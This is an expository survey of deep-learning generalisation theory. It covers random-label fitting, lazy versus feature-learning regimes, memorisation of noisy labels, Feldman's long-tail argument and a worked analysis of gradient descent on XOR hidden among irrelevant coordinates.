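# Do overparameterised networks trained by gradient descent learn features or fit noise?

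## The question and the concepts it needs

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. Training changes them a little at a time until the function gives the right answers on a set of examples, called the training set, in the hope that it will also be right on new ones. Many modern networks are *overparameterised*, meaning they have enough parameters to fit their training set exactly, whatever the labels (the answers attached to the examples) are. Such a network can fit its data by learning structure that also holds for new examples, by memorising the incidental details of each training example, or by some of both, and we can't tell which from a perfect training score.

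In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) constructed a two-layer network that can fit any labelling of n distinct examples, each a list of d numbers, with only 2n + d parameters. The network uses d parameters to define a direction along which the n inputs fall at different positions, n to place a threshold just below each position, and n as output weights, one per threshold. Setting these weights in order from the lowest position up gives each input its label without changing the answers below it. The construction works whatever the inputs represent, and Zhang and colleagues found that ordinary image classifiers could fit random labels too.

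Yet networks of this kind often predict well. Classical learning theory explains good prediction by limits on what a model can fit, but these networks have hardly any such limit. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) argue in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* that many functions fit the same data perfectly but differ everywhere else, so the explanation has to lie in which of them training picks. A popular answer is that training picks a "simple" one, but Sterkenburg and colleagues object that no theorem ties the simplicity of a single function to its accuracy on new data, so calling the function simple does not explain why it predicts well. If they are right, there is good reason to look at particular cases where we can check what a network has learned.

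### A network small enough to follow

Much of the theory concerns the two-layer ReLU network

f(x) = Σⱼ aⱼ max(0, wⱼ·x), with j running from 1 to m.

The input x is a list of d numbers. The network has m hidden neurons, and m is called its width. Neuron j has a weight vector wⱼ and outputs wⱼ·x when that product is positive and zero otherwise (the "ReLU" cut-off). The number aⱼ sets the size and sign of neuron j's contribution to the network's output f(x). With two classes, labelled +1 and −1, the sign of f(x) is the predicted label. A *feature* is a function of the input, often a direction in input space, that hidden neurons respond to. A *useful feature* predicts the correct label on new data as well as on the training set.

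Training minimises a loss, which measures how badly the network fits the training data. A common choice is the average of log(1 + exp(−yᵢf(xᵢ))) over the n training examples. This loss shrinks as each f(xᵢ) takes the sign of its label yᵢ and grows in magnitude. Gradient descent starts from random weights, whose size is the *initialisation scale*. Each step moves all the weights θ a short way downhill by replacing θ with θ − η∇L(θ), where L is the loss, ∇L is its slope and η is the step size.

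*Training error* is the share of training examples on which the prediction differs from the given label, and *test error* is the same share on fresh examples. *Label noise* means wrong labels in the training set, for instance labels flipped at random with probability r. A network *interpolates* if it fits every training example, including the wrongly labelled ones. If fresh labels are noisy at the same rate, even the best possible rule errs on a fraction r of them. An interpolating network has zero training error, so the gap between its two errors is at least r however much data there is. Sterkenburg and colleagues therefore regard guarantees about that gap as useless here.

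Interpolating noisy data is *benign overfitting* if test error is still close to the best possible, and *harmful overfitting* if it is well above that. *Benign Overfitting and Grokking in ReLU Networks for XOR Cluster Data* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) divides harmful overfitting into "catastrophic", where test performance is no better than guessing, and "tempered", where it is between guessing and near-optimal.

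### XOR on four points

XOR, short for "exclusive or", is the simplest labelling that forces a network to use its hidden layer. Each of the two inputs is +1 or −1, and the label y is +1 when they differ and −1 when they agree, so y = −x₁x₂. The four points are μ₁ = (1, −1) and −μ₁, with label +1, and μ₂ = (1, 1) and −μ₂, with label −1.

A linear rule predicts the sign of w·x + b. It classifies both positive points correctly only if w·μ₁ + b > 0 and −w·μ₁ + b > 0, and adding these gives b > 0. The negative points give b < 0 in the same way, so no choice of w and b classifies all the points correctly.

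Four ReLU neurons can do it, one pointing at each of the four points:

| Input (x₁, x₂) | Label | max(0, μ₁·x) | max(0, −μ₁·x) | max(0, μ₂·x) | max(0, −μ₂·x) | f(x) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, −1) | +1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | +2 |
| (−1, 1) | +1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | +2 |
| (1, 1) | −1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | −2 |
| (−1, −1) | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | −2 |

The first two neurons have output weight +1 and the last two have −1. Since max(0, t) + max(0, −t) = |t|, the network computes f(x) = |μ₁·x| − |μ₂·x|. In *Random Feature Amplification*, Frei, Chatterji and Bartlett (2023) found that gradient descent on a noisy version of this problem produces a network that follows essentially the same rule.

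### Fixed features and feature learning

The weight vectors in that solution point in exactly the right directions. At the start of training they point anywhere, and it is not a given that training turns them. Near the starting weights θ₀ one can approximate the network by a straight-line expansion:

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀)·(θ − θ₀),

where ∇f lists how fast the output changes with each weight. This list depends on the input and on the random start, and on nothing that happens afterwards. For the ReLU network its entries are max(0, wⱼ·x), together with aⱼx for each neuron that is switched on at x, all evaluated at the starting weights. So if the approximation holds throughout training, training can only decide how much each entry counts. The entries are the features, and they stay as random as they were at the start.

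A network in this *fixed-feature regime* behaves like a kernel method, which predicts by comparing a new input with the training inputs using a fixed measure of similarity. Here the measure is the dot product ∇f(x; θ₀)·∇f(x′; θ₀), called the neural tangent kernel (NTK), and training in this regime is called "NTK" or "lazy" training. Each weight moves so little that the hidden layer is practically unchanged, but the many small moves add up to a large change in the output. The alternative is *feature learning*, in which training moves the hidden layers towards directions relevant to the task.

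Scale largely determines which regime a network ends up in. Suppose the sum that defines f is multiplied by c, and all starting weights are around 1. To fit labels of ±1, the output must change by about 1. If all m neurons shift together by an amount δ, the output changes by about m·c·δ, so δ must be about 1/(mc). With c = 1/√m, each neuron moves by about 1/√m, which shrinks towards zero as the network gets wider, so the features become nearly fixed. With c = 1/m, each neuron has to move by about 1 whatever the width. *Disentangling feature and lazy training in deep neural networks* (2019) reports this dependence on output scale and width from experiments with deep networks.

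Large starting weights act like a large output multiplier, because multiplying both layers' starting weights by λ multiplies the output by λ². In *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018) proved a general result about output multipliers that is not specific to neural networks. If the output starts at zero, then over a fixed training time the weights of a model with output multiplier α move by an amount of order 1/α, and the model's output differs from that of its linearised copy by an amount of the same order.

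Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, reproduce an experiment by Chizat and colleagues that shows this switch. A network of width 200 is trained to match a target network of three neurons. With c = 0.1/m, the weight vectors grow and gather around the three target directions, while with c = 30/m they barely move. The loss falls in both runs. On XOR, *Emergent Riemannian geometry over learning discrete computations on continuous manifolds* (2025) reports that networks with small starting weights gave correct answers in a region of inputs held out of training, but networks in the fixed-feature regime did not.

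The two regimes are less distinct in practice than in theory. According to *Get rich quick* (2024), changing the relative scale of the two layers can move a network from one regime to the other even when all the weights are small. *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a continuum, on which intermediate settings sometimes give the best predictions. In *Mean field sequence*, Dmitry and Lauren point out that the two regimes are strictly properties of infinitely wide networks, so some mechanisms in a real network may resemble the first regime and others the second.

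Simon and colleagues note that researchers still dispute the definition of feature learning, and agree only that hidden activations must change during training. That change need not be an improvement. Göring, London and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Feature Learning from Generalization in Neural Networks*, trained image networks on true labels and on shuffled ones, and found that they could not distinguish the two by how far the tangent kernel had moved. Petrini and Vanden-Eijnden (2022), in *Learning sparse features can lead to overfitting in neural networks*, even report that fully connected networks classify images worse when they learn features than when their features stay fixed. A large movement of the weights is therefore weak evidence of a useful feature unless one also knows where they moved.

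### Three things called noise

The word "noise" covers wrong labels, irrelevant input directions and misleading cues, and they do quite different things to a network.

No general rule predicts which labels have been randomly flipped, so a network can fit this label noise only by *memorisation*, which means fitting a training example using details that carry no information about other examples.

Those details come from irrelevant input directions. The XOR inputs can be extended from two coordinates to d, each +1 or −1 at random, with the label still depending only on the first two. Glasgow (2023), in *SGD Finds then Tunes Features in Two-Layer Neural Networks*, writes each input as x = z + ξ, where z holds the first two coordinates and ξ the rest. The *signal subspace* consists of the few input directions on which the correct label depends, here the plane that contains z. The *orthogonal noise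 subspace* consists of all directions at right angles to it. An input's components in those directions vary from example to example and carry no information about the label, but they do identify the example. The *signal-to-noise ratio* compares the size of the two parts. Exact definitions differ between settings; here the squared length of z is 2 and that of ξ is d − 2, so the ratio is 2/(d − 2), or about 0.002 for d = 1,000.

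A *misleading cue*, also called a spurious feature, correlates with the label in training but does not determine it. Suppose a third coordinate happened to equal the XOR label in 95% of cases. A network could use only that coordinate and be right 95% of the time, both in training and on fresh data from the same source. Its accuracy would fall to chance if the coordinate stopped correlating with the label. This failure involves no memorisation, and an ordinary test set would not expose it. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (Freeborn, 2026) discusses the wider problem of predictions that hold only within the range of the training data, under the name "brittleness under distribution shift".

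### Learning features while fitting noise

A network can learn features and memorise noise at the same time. The signal and noise subspaces are orthogonal, so a weight vector can have a component in each, and the two components add up in the output.

Fitting wrong labels can be harmless, as a hand-made example shows. Suppose XOR has 10,000 irrelevant coordinates and 100 training examples have flipped labels. The four-neuron network gives every input a score of size 2 with the correct sign. We add a term u·x, which takes two more neurons because max(0, u·x) − max(0, −u·x) = u·x. Let u be 4/10,000 times the sum of yᵢξᵢ over the 100 flipped examples, where yᵢ is the flipped label and ξᵢ contains the irrelevant coordinates. On a flipped example, its own entry in the sum contributes 4yᵢ, which outweighs the −2yᵢ from the first four neurons. The other 99 entries add a random amount of typical size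 0.4, since two random strings of 10,000 signs are nearly at right angles. On a new example, all 100 entries together also come to about 0.4, too little to change the sign of a score of 2. The six neurons therefore fit every wrong label and still get nearly every new case right. With only 100 irrelevant coordinates and a multiplier of 4/100, the added term would have a typical size of 4 and would often outweigh the correct score.

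Whether gradient descent finds such a solution is a separate question. A network may or may not learn useful features, and it may or may not fit wrong labels. Researchers have observed or proved something close to each of the four combinations.

- Features without fitted noise: Frei and colleagues proved that on XOR clusters with some corrupted labels, gradient descent stopped early classifies every correctly labelled training example as labelled and contradicts every corrupted label.
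- Features and fitted noise together: Xu and colleagues proved that on similar data with a lower signal-to-noise ratio, a network can reach near-perfect accuracy on new examples while it fits all the flipped labels.
- Fitted noise without features: the same network, after its first training step, already fits every label and does no better than a coin toss on new examples.
- Neither: Chizat and colleagues trained a wide image network in the fixed-feature regime on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, and got 55.0% accuracy in training and 56.7% in testing, against 99.4% and 91.0% with normal training.

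The last case is a looser example than the others because nobody had added wrong labels. Chizat and colleagues attribute the poor fit to gradient descent solving the linearised problem very slowly, so it does not prove that fixed features cannot memorise. The network of Xu and colleagues moves from the third combination to the second while its training accuracy stays at 100%. A rise in test accuracy long after training accuracy has become perfect is called *grokking*.

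A network can learn something useful even from purely random labels. *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) reports that training an image network on random labels first sometimes helps it learn a later task and sometimes hurts.

### Why the data are artificial

In the XOR problem, the researcher chooses the directions that determine the label, whereas nobody can list the directions that determine whether a photograph shows a cat. The researcher can therefore split every weight vector into a signal part and an orthogonal part, as Glasgow does, and measure both during training. A random weight vector in d dimensions has on average 2/d of its squared length in the two-dimensional signal subspace, or 0.2% when d = 1,000. If that share climbs towards 100% during training, the neuron has learned the feature, regardless of the training error.

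Artificial data also allow exact statements about *sample complexity*, the number of examples a method needs to reach low test error. For XOR hidden among d coordinates, fixed-feature training needs on the order of d² examples. Glasgow proved that ordinary training of both layers needs only d, up to logarithmic factors.

Gaps that large do not necessarily carry over to natural data. Göring and colleagues compared trained networks with their fixed-feature counterparts on artificial targets that depend on a few coordinates, and the trained networks were better by orders of magnitude beyond roughly 1,000 examples. On CIFAR-10, the two performed similarly until about 10,000 examples. Finding a few hidden directions seems to help more on such toy problems than on photographs, and the toy results are best read as showing what gradient descent can do and how it does it.

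## Image classifiers trained on wrong labels

Even with photographs, a researcher can change the labels and check how many of the new ones a network learns to output.

### Random labels

In 2016, Zhang and colleagues replaced every label with a random one. Their main data set was CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training and 10,000 test images. They used small versions of Inception and AlexNet, which are convolutional networks (they apply the same small filters all over the image), and two multilayer perceptrons, which are stacks of fully connected layers. They trained the networks with stochastic gradient descent, which estimates the slope of the loss from a small batch of examples at each step, and used the same settings for true and random labels. The accuracies below are percentages from training without any explicit safeguard against overfitting.

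| Network | Parameters | True labels: training | True labels: test | Random labels: training | Random labels: test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 100.0 | 85.75 | 100.0 | 9.78 |
| Small AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 100.0 | 76.07 | 99.82 | 9.86 |
| Perceptron, 3 hidden layers of 512 | 1,735,178 | 100.0 | 52.39 | 100.0 | 10.48 |
| Perceptron, 1 hidden layer of 512 | 1,209,866 | 100.0 | 50.51 | 99.34 | 10.61 |

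The networks trained on random labels fitted nearly all of their training data but did no better on the test set than guessing, which gives 10%. Random labels lengthened training by only a small constant factor. On ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, a larger Inception network fitted 95.20% of the random labels. The CIFAR-10 networks could also fit images made of random pixels, and began to do so sooner than they fitted random labels on real photographs. Zhang and colleagues suggest that random images lie further apart than photographs of the same class, which makes arbitrary labels easier to fit.

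They also replaced each label, with probability p, by a class drawn at random. With ten classes, a tenth of the draws return the correct label, so the fraction of wrong labels is r = 0.9p. The networks fitted the training set perfectly at every p, while test error rose steadily towards 90%. At intermediate p, the networks were therefore both using the remaining signal and fitting the noise.

These results ruled out explanations of good prediction that rest on capacity alone. Rademacher complexity, a standard measure of capacity, is computed by giving the n training inputs random labels σᵢ of ±1, finding the function h in the model class that maximises (1/n) Σᵢ σᵢh(xᵢ), and averaging that maximum over many random labellings. If the result is small, a theorem guarantees a small gap between training and test error. For networks that can fit any labelling, it is about 1, the highest possible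 value, so the theorem guarantees nothing useful. The measure also doesn't depend on the true labels, so it is the same for both Inception runs in the table, yet their test errors were about 14% and 90%. Uniform stability, which limits how much replacing one training example can change the result of training, doesn't depend on the labels either and fails for the same reason.

Explicit regularisation (deliberate measures against overfitting) did not fully explain why the networks generalised. Data augmentation (training on altered copies of the images) and weight decay (a penalty on large weights) raised Inception's test accuracy on CIFAR-10 only from 85.75% to 89.05%. On ImageNet, a network trained with weight decay and dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, still fitted 91.18% of the random labels.

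Whether gradient descent itself favours solutions that predict well remained an open question. In a linear model that starts from zero weights, gradient descent finds the smallest weights that fit the data exactly. Zhang and colleagues fitted MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, with a kernel method of this kind and got a test error of 1.2%. Preprocessing the images halved the error but increased the size of the solution from about 220 to 390, so small weights cannot fully explain the low error. *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) still describes the puzzle as lacking a satisfactory answer.

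### Shared patterns before exceptions

A network that can memorise its whole training set does not necessarily do so when the labels are correct. In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) trained a perceptron on MNIST for one epoch (a single pass through the training set) from 100 random starts, and counted how often it misclassified each of 1,000 examples. It classified many digits correctly almost every time and misclassified others almost every time. When they replaced the images with random noise, the differences between examples were no larger than chance would produce. If the network stored each example separately, we would not expect some to be easier than others, so the easy digits are evidence that it learned shared patterns.

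Arpit and colleagues corrupted between 20% and 80% of the labels in MNIST and CIFAR-10. Accuracy on held-out images peaked before the network had fitted most of its training set, then fell as the network fitted the wrong labels. They also measured what share of held-out images the network would classify differently after a change to the pixels too small to see. This share rose greatly during this later stage of training, which suggests that the network was dividing the input space more finely to fit the wrong labels.

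Arpit and colleagues also found that larger networks predicted better on MNIST when some of the examples were noisy. They conjecture that spare capacity lets a network fit the noise without disturbing what it has learned from real data, much as the six-neuron XOR network does. However, they saw no such benefit of size with random labels on CIFAR-10.

### When the wrong labels go in

Baygorrea and Gomes (2026), in *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks*, followed the two stages on the corrupted examples. They replaced a fraction r of the labels on the 60,000 MNIST training digits, each with one of the nine wrong digits chosen at random. They then trained a perceptron with two hidden layers of 512 neurons for 200 epochs, with ten runs at each noise rate.

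Two fractions of the corrupted examples were recorded after every epoch. The *retained fraction* is the share for which the network predicts the true digit, and the *memorised fraction* is the share for which it predicts the wrong training label. Test accuracy was measured on clean labels.

| Noise rate r | Retained, epoch 5 | Memorised, epoch 200 | Best test accuracy | Test accuracy, epoch 200 |
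|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.963 | 0.979 | 0.973 | 0.855 |
| 0.4 | 0.957 | 0.980 | 0.965 | 0.659 |
| 0.6 | 0.938 | 0.974 | 0.948 | 0.430 |
| 0.8 | 0.828 | 0.962 | 0.863 | 0.200 |

At epoch 5 the memorised fraction was at most 0.03. The network's predictions differed from most of the wrong labels it had just been trained on, even at r = 0.8, where four labels in five were wrong. At that noise level, 20% of the sevens still carry the label 7, while each wrong digit appears on only about 9% of them. The true digit is still the most common label, so a network that responds to what sevens have in common will predict it.

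Test accuracy peaked between epochs 3 and 6. Memorisation began later, around epochs 10 to 12, when the memorised fraction passed 0.1, and was half complete around epochs 18 to 23. By epoch 200, test accuracy had fallen to slightly above 1 − r at the lower noise rates and to 1 − r at r = 0.8, about what copying the label of the most similar training image would achieve. In Xu and colleagues' terms, this is tempered harmful overfitting, at least up to r = 0.6. With clean labels, accuracy peaked at 98.6% and ended at 98.5%, so long training alone barely reduced it.

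The noisy runs in the table used Adam, a variant of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each weight. They ended with 96% to 99% of their training labels fitted, so none quite interpolated. When Baygorrea and Gomes switched to stochastic gradient descent, every run interpolated, but the average drop in test accuracy from the best epoch was about the same, at around 40 percentage points, so fitting the last few labels made little difference.

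How the labels are corrupted matters more. In one variant, every corrupted digit received the next digit as its label, so that a 3 became a 4. At r = 0.4, the network matched 21% of the wrong labels after one epoch, mostly because it had picked up this regularity in the noise rather than memorised individual images. The expected match rate would be 19% even if its predictions had nothing to do with which images were corrupted. After a correction for chance, memorisation at this noise rate began around epoch 7.

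When every training label was drawn from the nine wrong digits, test accuracy fell to 0.5%, far below the 10% expected from guessing. The labels still carried information about which digit each image was not, and the network had learned it. Labels drawn from all ten digits carry no such information, and training on them gave 10.1% accuracy. A network can therefore learn useful features from a training set with no correct labels, although its test accuracy will not reveal them.

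Baygorrea and Gomes found a similar progression on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small clothing images, when the wrong labels were random. All their runs used the same perceptron, so the exact epochs may not apply to other networks.

### Training on after the noise is fitted

Further training sometimes partly reverses the damage from wrong labels. In *Deep Exploration of Epoch-wise Double Descent in Noisy Data*, Kubo, Uda and Iida (2026) gave 30% of the CIFAR-10 training images wrong labels and trained perceptrons with two, four and six hidden layers. All three networks fitted the correctly labelled images before the mislabelled ones. In the largest network, test loss fell, rose as the network fitted the wrong labels, and began to fall again after about 7,000 epochs, a pattern called *epoch-wise double descent*. The two smaller networks eventually fitted the wrong labels about as well as the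 largest did, but their test loss did not fall a second time within a million epochs. These epoch counts are not comparable with those of Baygorrea and Gomes, whose step size with Adam was a hundred times larger.

Kubo and colleagues studied how a network can give different answers to similar images. They compared the average hidden activity for, say, frogs labelled "frog" with that for frogs carrying other labels. The two averages moved apart as the network fitted the wrong labels, mostly in the later layers. In the four- and six-layer networks, the activity for correctly classified test images stayed close to that for correctly labelled training images. They propose that a small part of the network handles the general patterns and leaves the rest free to memorise. They also found a neuron in the second hidden layer of the largest network whose output grew to more than ten times the typical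 size at about the time test loss began to fall. They suggest that this neuron helps compress the input.

The evidence for this account is weak. The network with four hidden layers separated the two groups about as well as the largest one, and it had unusually active neurons late in training, yet its test loss did not fall a second time. Kubo and colleagues suggest that separation may be necessary for recovery, but it isn't enough. They call the final state benign overfitting, but a falling test loss does not show that the error is close to the lowest possible.

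### Why memorising can help

Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, argues that some memorisation is necessary for the best possible accuracy. In the results described so far, it has been harmful or, at best, harmless. Work on benign overfitting had shown that interpolation can be harmless, but it gave no reason to fit every training example, because methods that do not interpolate do just as well on the problems it studied.

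Feldman observes that a class such as "bird" contains many kinds of image, with different species, angles and backgrounds. A few kinds are common and a great many are rare, so the distribution is *long-tailed*. Some kinds will appear exactly once in a training set. If the label of such a singleton can't be inferred from the other examples, the learner has to memorise it or guess. Memorising it helps if the kind turns up again in new data, but is nearly useless if the kind is too rare to reappear. The learner cannot tell from one example which is the case.

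Numbers make the trade-off clearer. Take n = 1,000 training examples and two possible labels, with the label of each kind decided by a coin toss. Half of all data comes from 500 uncommon kinds, each with probability 1/1,000. The other half comes from 500,000 very rare kinds, each with probability 1/1,000,000. (Feldman uses this two-frequency distribution for general n.)

- An uncommon kind appears exactly once in training with probability 1,000 × (1/1,000) × (999/1,000)⁹⁹⁹ ≈ 0.37, so about 184 of the 500 are singletons.
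- Nearly all of the roughly 500 examples of very rare kinds are singletons as well. The learner sees about 684 singletons and doesn't know which 184 matter.
- Memorising one of the 184 raises accuracy on its kind from 50% to 100%. The kind makes up 1/1,000 of new data, so test error falls by 0.05 percentage points. For all 184 together, the gain is 9.2 points.
- Memorising the other 500 gains about 0.025 points in total.

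A learner that memorises every singleton has a test error of about 34%, compared with 43% for one that guesses on all of them. Most of what the first learner memorises is useless, but it can't get the lower error any other way.

The same reasoning applies when a fraction r of the labels is flipped. A singleton's label is then right with probability 1 − r, which is still better than a guess if r is below one half, and the gain from memorising is multiplied by 1 − 2r. At r = 0.1, memorising every singleton still gains about 7.4 points, although about 68 of the memorised labels are wrong. But when a kind has many training examples, the correct label can be learned from the others, so fitting a wrong one can only do harm. MNIST is closer to this second case, which helps explain why Baygorrea and Gomes saw such large losses.

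Feldman models a more realistic tail with 50,000 kinds, where the frequency of the i-th most common kind is proportional to 1/i, and 50,000 training examples in ten classes. About 17% of the examples are then singletons, and a learner that does not fit them has an error about 7 points above the optimum of roughly 15%. The result depends on many kinds having a frequency near 1/n. If all kinds are much more common or much rarer than that, memorising singletons gains almost nothing. The result also depends on labels that cannot be inferred from other kinds, so memorising helps a network less if its features carry over well from one kind to another.

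Feldman defines the memorisation value of example i as the probability that a network trained on the full set predicts yᵢ for xᵢ, minus the same probability for a network trained without that example. This is broader than fitting an example by details that carry no information about others, because a photo of a rare bird can have a high memorisation value and still help the network recognise other birds of that species.

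### Testing the argument on photographs

In *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, Feldman and Zhang (2020) trained 4,000 networks each for MNIST and CIFAR-100 (a set of small photographs in 100 classes) and 2,000 for ImageNet, each on a random 70% of the data. For each example, they compared the networks trained with it to those trained without it. They could use the same networks for every example, whereas leaving out each example in turn would have taken millions of training runs.

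The same comparison gives the *influence* of a training image on a test image, which is how much including the training image raises the probability of classifying the test image correctly. Feldman and Zhang looked for pairs from the same class in which the training image had a memorisation value of at least 0.25 and an influence of at least 0.15. They found 35 pairs in MNIST, 1,015 in CIFAR-100 and 1,641 in ImageNet. The CIFAR-100 pairs involved 888 test images, nearly 9% of the test set, and 774 of these were paired with only one training image.

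They then removed the training images in the CIFAR-100 pairs and trained again. Test accuracy fell from 76.06% to 73.52%. Almost all of the drop came from the 888 test images in those pairs, where accuracy fell from 72.14% to 45.38%. This matches Feldman's prediction that a rare training example helps the network classify images of the same kind and few others.

Some of the effect comes from flaws in the data. Pairs with an influence above 0.4 were almost always near-duplicates or photographs from the same series, but more than 80% of the influences were lower, and those pairs mostly showed similar images from different sources. A bigger reservation is that at most 1,015 of the 18,099 CIFAR-100 training images that passed the memorisation threshold appear in a pair. The rest may have had smaller effects, or helped with kinds of image missing from the test set, but this count doesn't show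 that they were useful. The retraining experiment also removes examples altogether, so it is better evidence that rare examples are valuable than that a network has to fit them exactly.

Feldman and Zhang also tested where in the network memorisation happens. They froze the hidden layers of a network trained on all of CIFAR-100 and trained only a new final layer on random subsets of the images. Only 38 images passed the memorisation threshold. The frozen features already placed the memorised images close to others with the same label, so leaving an image out of the final layer's training hardly changed how the network classified it. Most of the memorisation was in the hidden layers, where feature learning also happens.

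A result from Arpit and colleagues seems to count against Feldman. With dropout, their networks fitted far fewer random labels but predicted about as well on real data, which suggests that memorisation is dispensable. Feldman replies that with true labels, almost all of the regularised networks still fitted their training sets nearly perfectly while reaching at most 78% test accuracy, so they must still have been memorising many labels. Only two regularisation techniques left the true training labels slightly underfitted, and with those two, networks that were less able to fit random labels did predict worse. Feldman's reading seems fair, though two techniques are a small sample.

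Later work has mostly extended the argument. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) cites support from language tasks but questions how closely the theoretical settings resemble typical data sets. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) proposes that a network may also combine rare features it has memorised to handle new cases.

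Feldman's basic model also leaves out the harm that memorising can do in real networks, because it assumes that memorising one label has no effect on predictions for other kinds of example. When Zhang and colleagues trained on ImageNet with true labels and no regularisation, test accuracy reached 63.16% and then fell to 59.80% by the end of training. The network therefore did better on test images before it had fitted nearly every training example, even without added label noise.

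## XOR hidden among irrelevant inputs

The signal directions are known in the XOR problem with irrelevant coordinates, unlike in photographs. Glasgow's 2023 analysis follows the neurons' weights from a random start until the network classifies nearly every new input correctly.

As before, an input x = z + ξ consists of d random signs and has the label −x₁x₂. The signal part z is ±μ₁ (label +1) or ±μ₂ (label −1), and ξ holds the irrelevant coordinates. No single coordinate helps predict the label, since each one, including x₁ and x₂, agrees with it only half the time. The product of x₁ and x₂ does determine the label, but there are about d²/2 pairs of coordinates to choose from.

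The network is f(x) = (1/m) Σⱼ aⱼ max(0, wⱼ·x). Each wⱼ starts in a random direction with a small length s, and each aⱼ starts at s or −s. Stochastic gradient descent trains both layers together, with a new batch of examples at every step. The loss is twice the usual logistic loss, and the step size η is scaled so that the factor 1/m does not slow the training of individual neurons.

### Three parts of a neuron

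A weight vector w has a component along μ₁, a component along μ₂ and a remainder at right angles to both. Which of the first two is useful depends on the neuron's output weight a. If a is positive, the neuron raises the output whenever it fires (that is, whenever w·x is positive), so it should respond to the points labelled +1, which lie along μ₁. If a is negative, it should respond along μ₂. Glasgow therefore writes

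w = w_sig + w_opp + w_orth.

The signal part w_sig is the component along the useful direction, the opposing part w_opp is the component along the other direction, and the orthogonal part w_orth lies in the noise subspace orthogonal to both.

Suppose that a is positive and w begins (0.3, −0.1, …). The component along μ₁ is (0.2, −0.2) and the component along μ₂ is (0.1, 0.1), so these are the signal and opposing parts. With a negative a they would swap roles. A network that solves XOR in the cleanest way has only signal parts. (In real networks, researchers have to estimate the signal directions before they can attempt a split like this.)

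### How the signal part grows

Because the starting weights are small, the network's output is close to zero at first. At zero output the loss has the same steepness on every example, so each neuron moves almost as if the others were absent. An example that makes the neuron fire pulls w by an amount proportional to a·y·x, and the other examples do not move w at all. The average change in one step is therefore

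η · a · (average of y·x, counting inputs on which the neuron is silent as zero).

To work this out, we need to know how often the neuron fires for each of the four values of z. It fires when w·z + w·ξ > 0. The term w·ξ adds up many small random contributions, so it is roughly Gaussian with mean zero and standard deviation ‖w_orth‖, the length of the orthogonal part. Near zero, a Gaussian with that standard deviation has density 1/(√(2π)‖w_orth‖). As long as w·z is small in comparison,

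P(fires | z) ≈ 1/2 + w·z / (√(2π)‖w_orth‖).

Now we average y·z over the four points. The constant 1/2 drops out, because μ₁ and −μ₁ have the same label and cancel, and so do μ₂ and −μ₂. The second term gives

(component of w along μ₁ − component of w along μ₂) / (√(2π)‖w_orth‖).

Multiplying by ηa gives the change in w within the signal plane. The size of a starts equal to the length of w and stays close to it during this phase. Since w is almost entirely orthogonal to the signal plane, |a|/‖w_orth‖ is about 1. Each step therefore multiplies the signal part by about 1 + 0.4η and the opposing part by about 1 − 0.4η, where 0.4 ≈ 1/√(2π). For a neuron with negative a, the minus sign swaps which component grows and which shrinks, and the useful one still grows.

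A neuron with positive a whose weights happen to point slightly towards μ₁ fires slightly more often on inputs containing μ₁ than on inputs containing −μ₁. Both kinds of input have label +1, and each moves the weights towards itself when the neuron fires. Inputs containing μ₁ do this slightly more often, so the weights turn further towards μ₁, which makes the imbalance larger at the next step.

The orthogonal part has no such feedback. For most ξ, w·ξ is large enough to determine on its own whether the neuron fires. The neuron then fires for all four values of z or for none. Two of these values have label +1 and two have label −1, so their contributions to the gradient along ξ cancel. The remainder is proportional to (w·z/‖w_orth‖)², which is of order 1/d at the start of training.

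Suppose d = 10,000 and η = 0.01. A random weight vector has about 1/√d = 1/100 of its length along any given direction, so the signal part starts at about 1/100 of the weight. It grows by a factor of about 1.004 per step, so it takes roughly 1,150 steps to grow a hundredfold and match the orthogonal part. This calculation illustrates the mechanism but can't predict a particular run, because the formula becomes inaccurate towards the end, when w·z is no longer small, and Glasgow's theorem holds only for sufficiently large d.

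The method needs about d examples because of sampling error. A batch of B examples estimates the average pull with a random error of order |a|/√B in each coordinate, and the true pull along the signal direction starts at about 0.4|a|/√d. The batch must therefore contain at least on the order of d examples for the signal to stand out in a single step. The number of steps grows only with log d, so the total number of examples is d times logarithmic factors.

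This derivation treated the output as exactly zero, but it isn't. Across all d directions, the resulting error in the gradient is much larger than the tiny pull along the signal. Glasgow's most important lemma for this phase shows that very little of the error falls in the signal plane. The inputs z + ξ and −z + ξ have the same label. If |w·ξ| is larger than |w·z|, the neuron fires on both or neither, and their pulls in the signal plane nearly cancel. Only pairs close to the neuron's firing threshold contribute much in that plane, which limits both the error and the signal. The signal is larger than the error for a substantial share of the neurons.

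### Why the whole network follows

After on the order of (log d)/η steps, for each of the four points, at least a tenth of all neurons lean towards it, and their signal parts are far larger than the typical size of the other parts. The output is no longer close to zero, so the neurons now affect one another through the loss.

A neuron that points at μ₁ fires on nearly every input containing μ₁ and almost never on one containing −μ₁. The gradient on its signal component is proportional to |a|, where a is its output weight, and the gradient on a is proportional to the length of the signal component. Each layer therefore speeds up the other, and both grow exponentially. In Glasgow's proof, this feedback keeps neurons that failed to find the signal from becoming important. If the output weights were fixed at equal sizes, neurons that found the signal and neurons that didn't could grow at similar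 linear rates, and the proof would no longer rule out a growing contribution from the latter.

The loss also evens out the network's confidence across the four clusters. Once the network classifies one cluster with high confidence, examples from that cluster contribute little to the gradient. The cluster with the lowest confidence contributes most, so its confidence catches up. At the end of this phase, the expected loss on a new example tends to zero as d grows.

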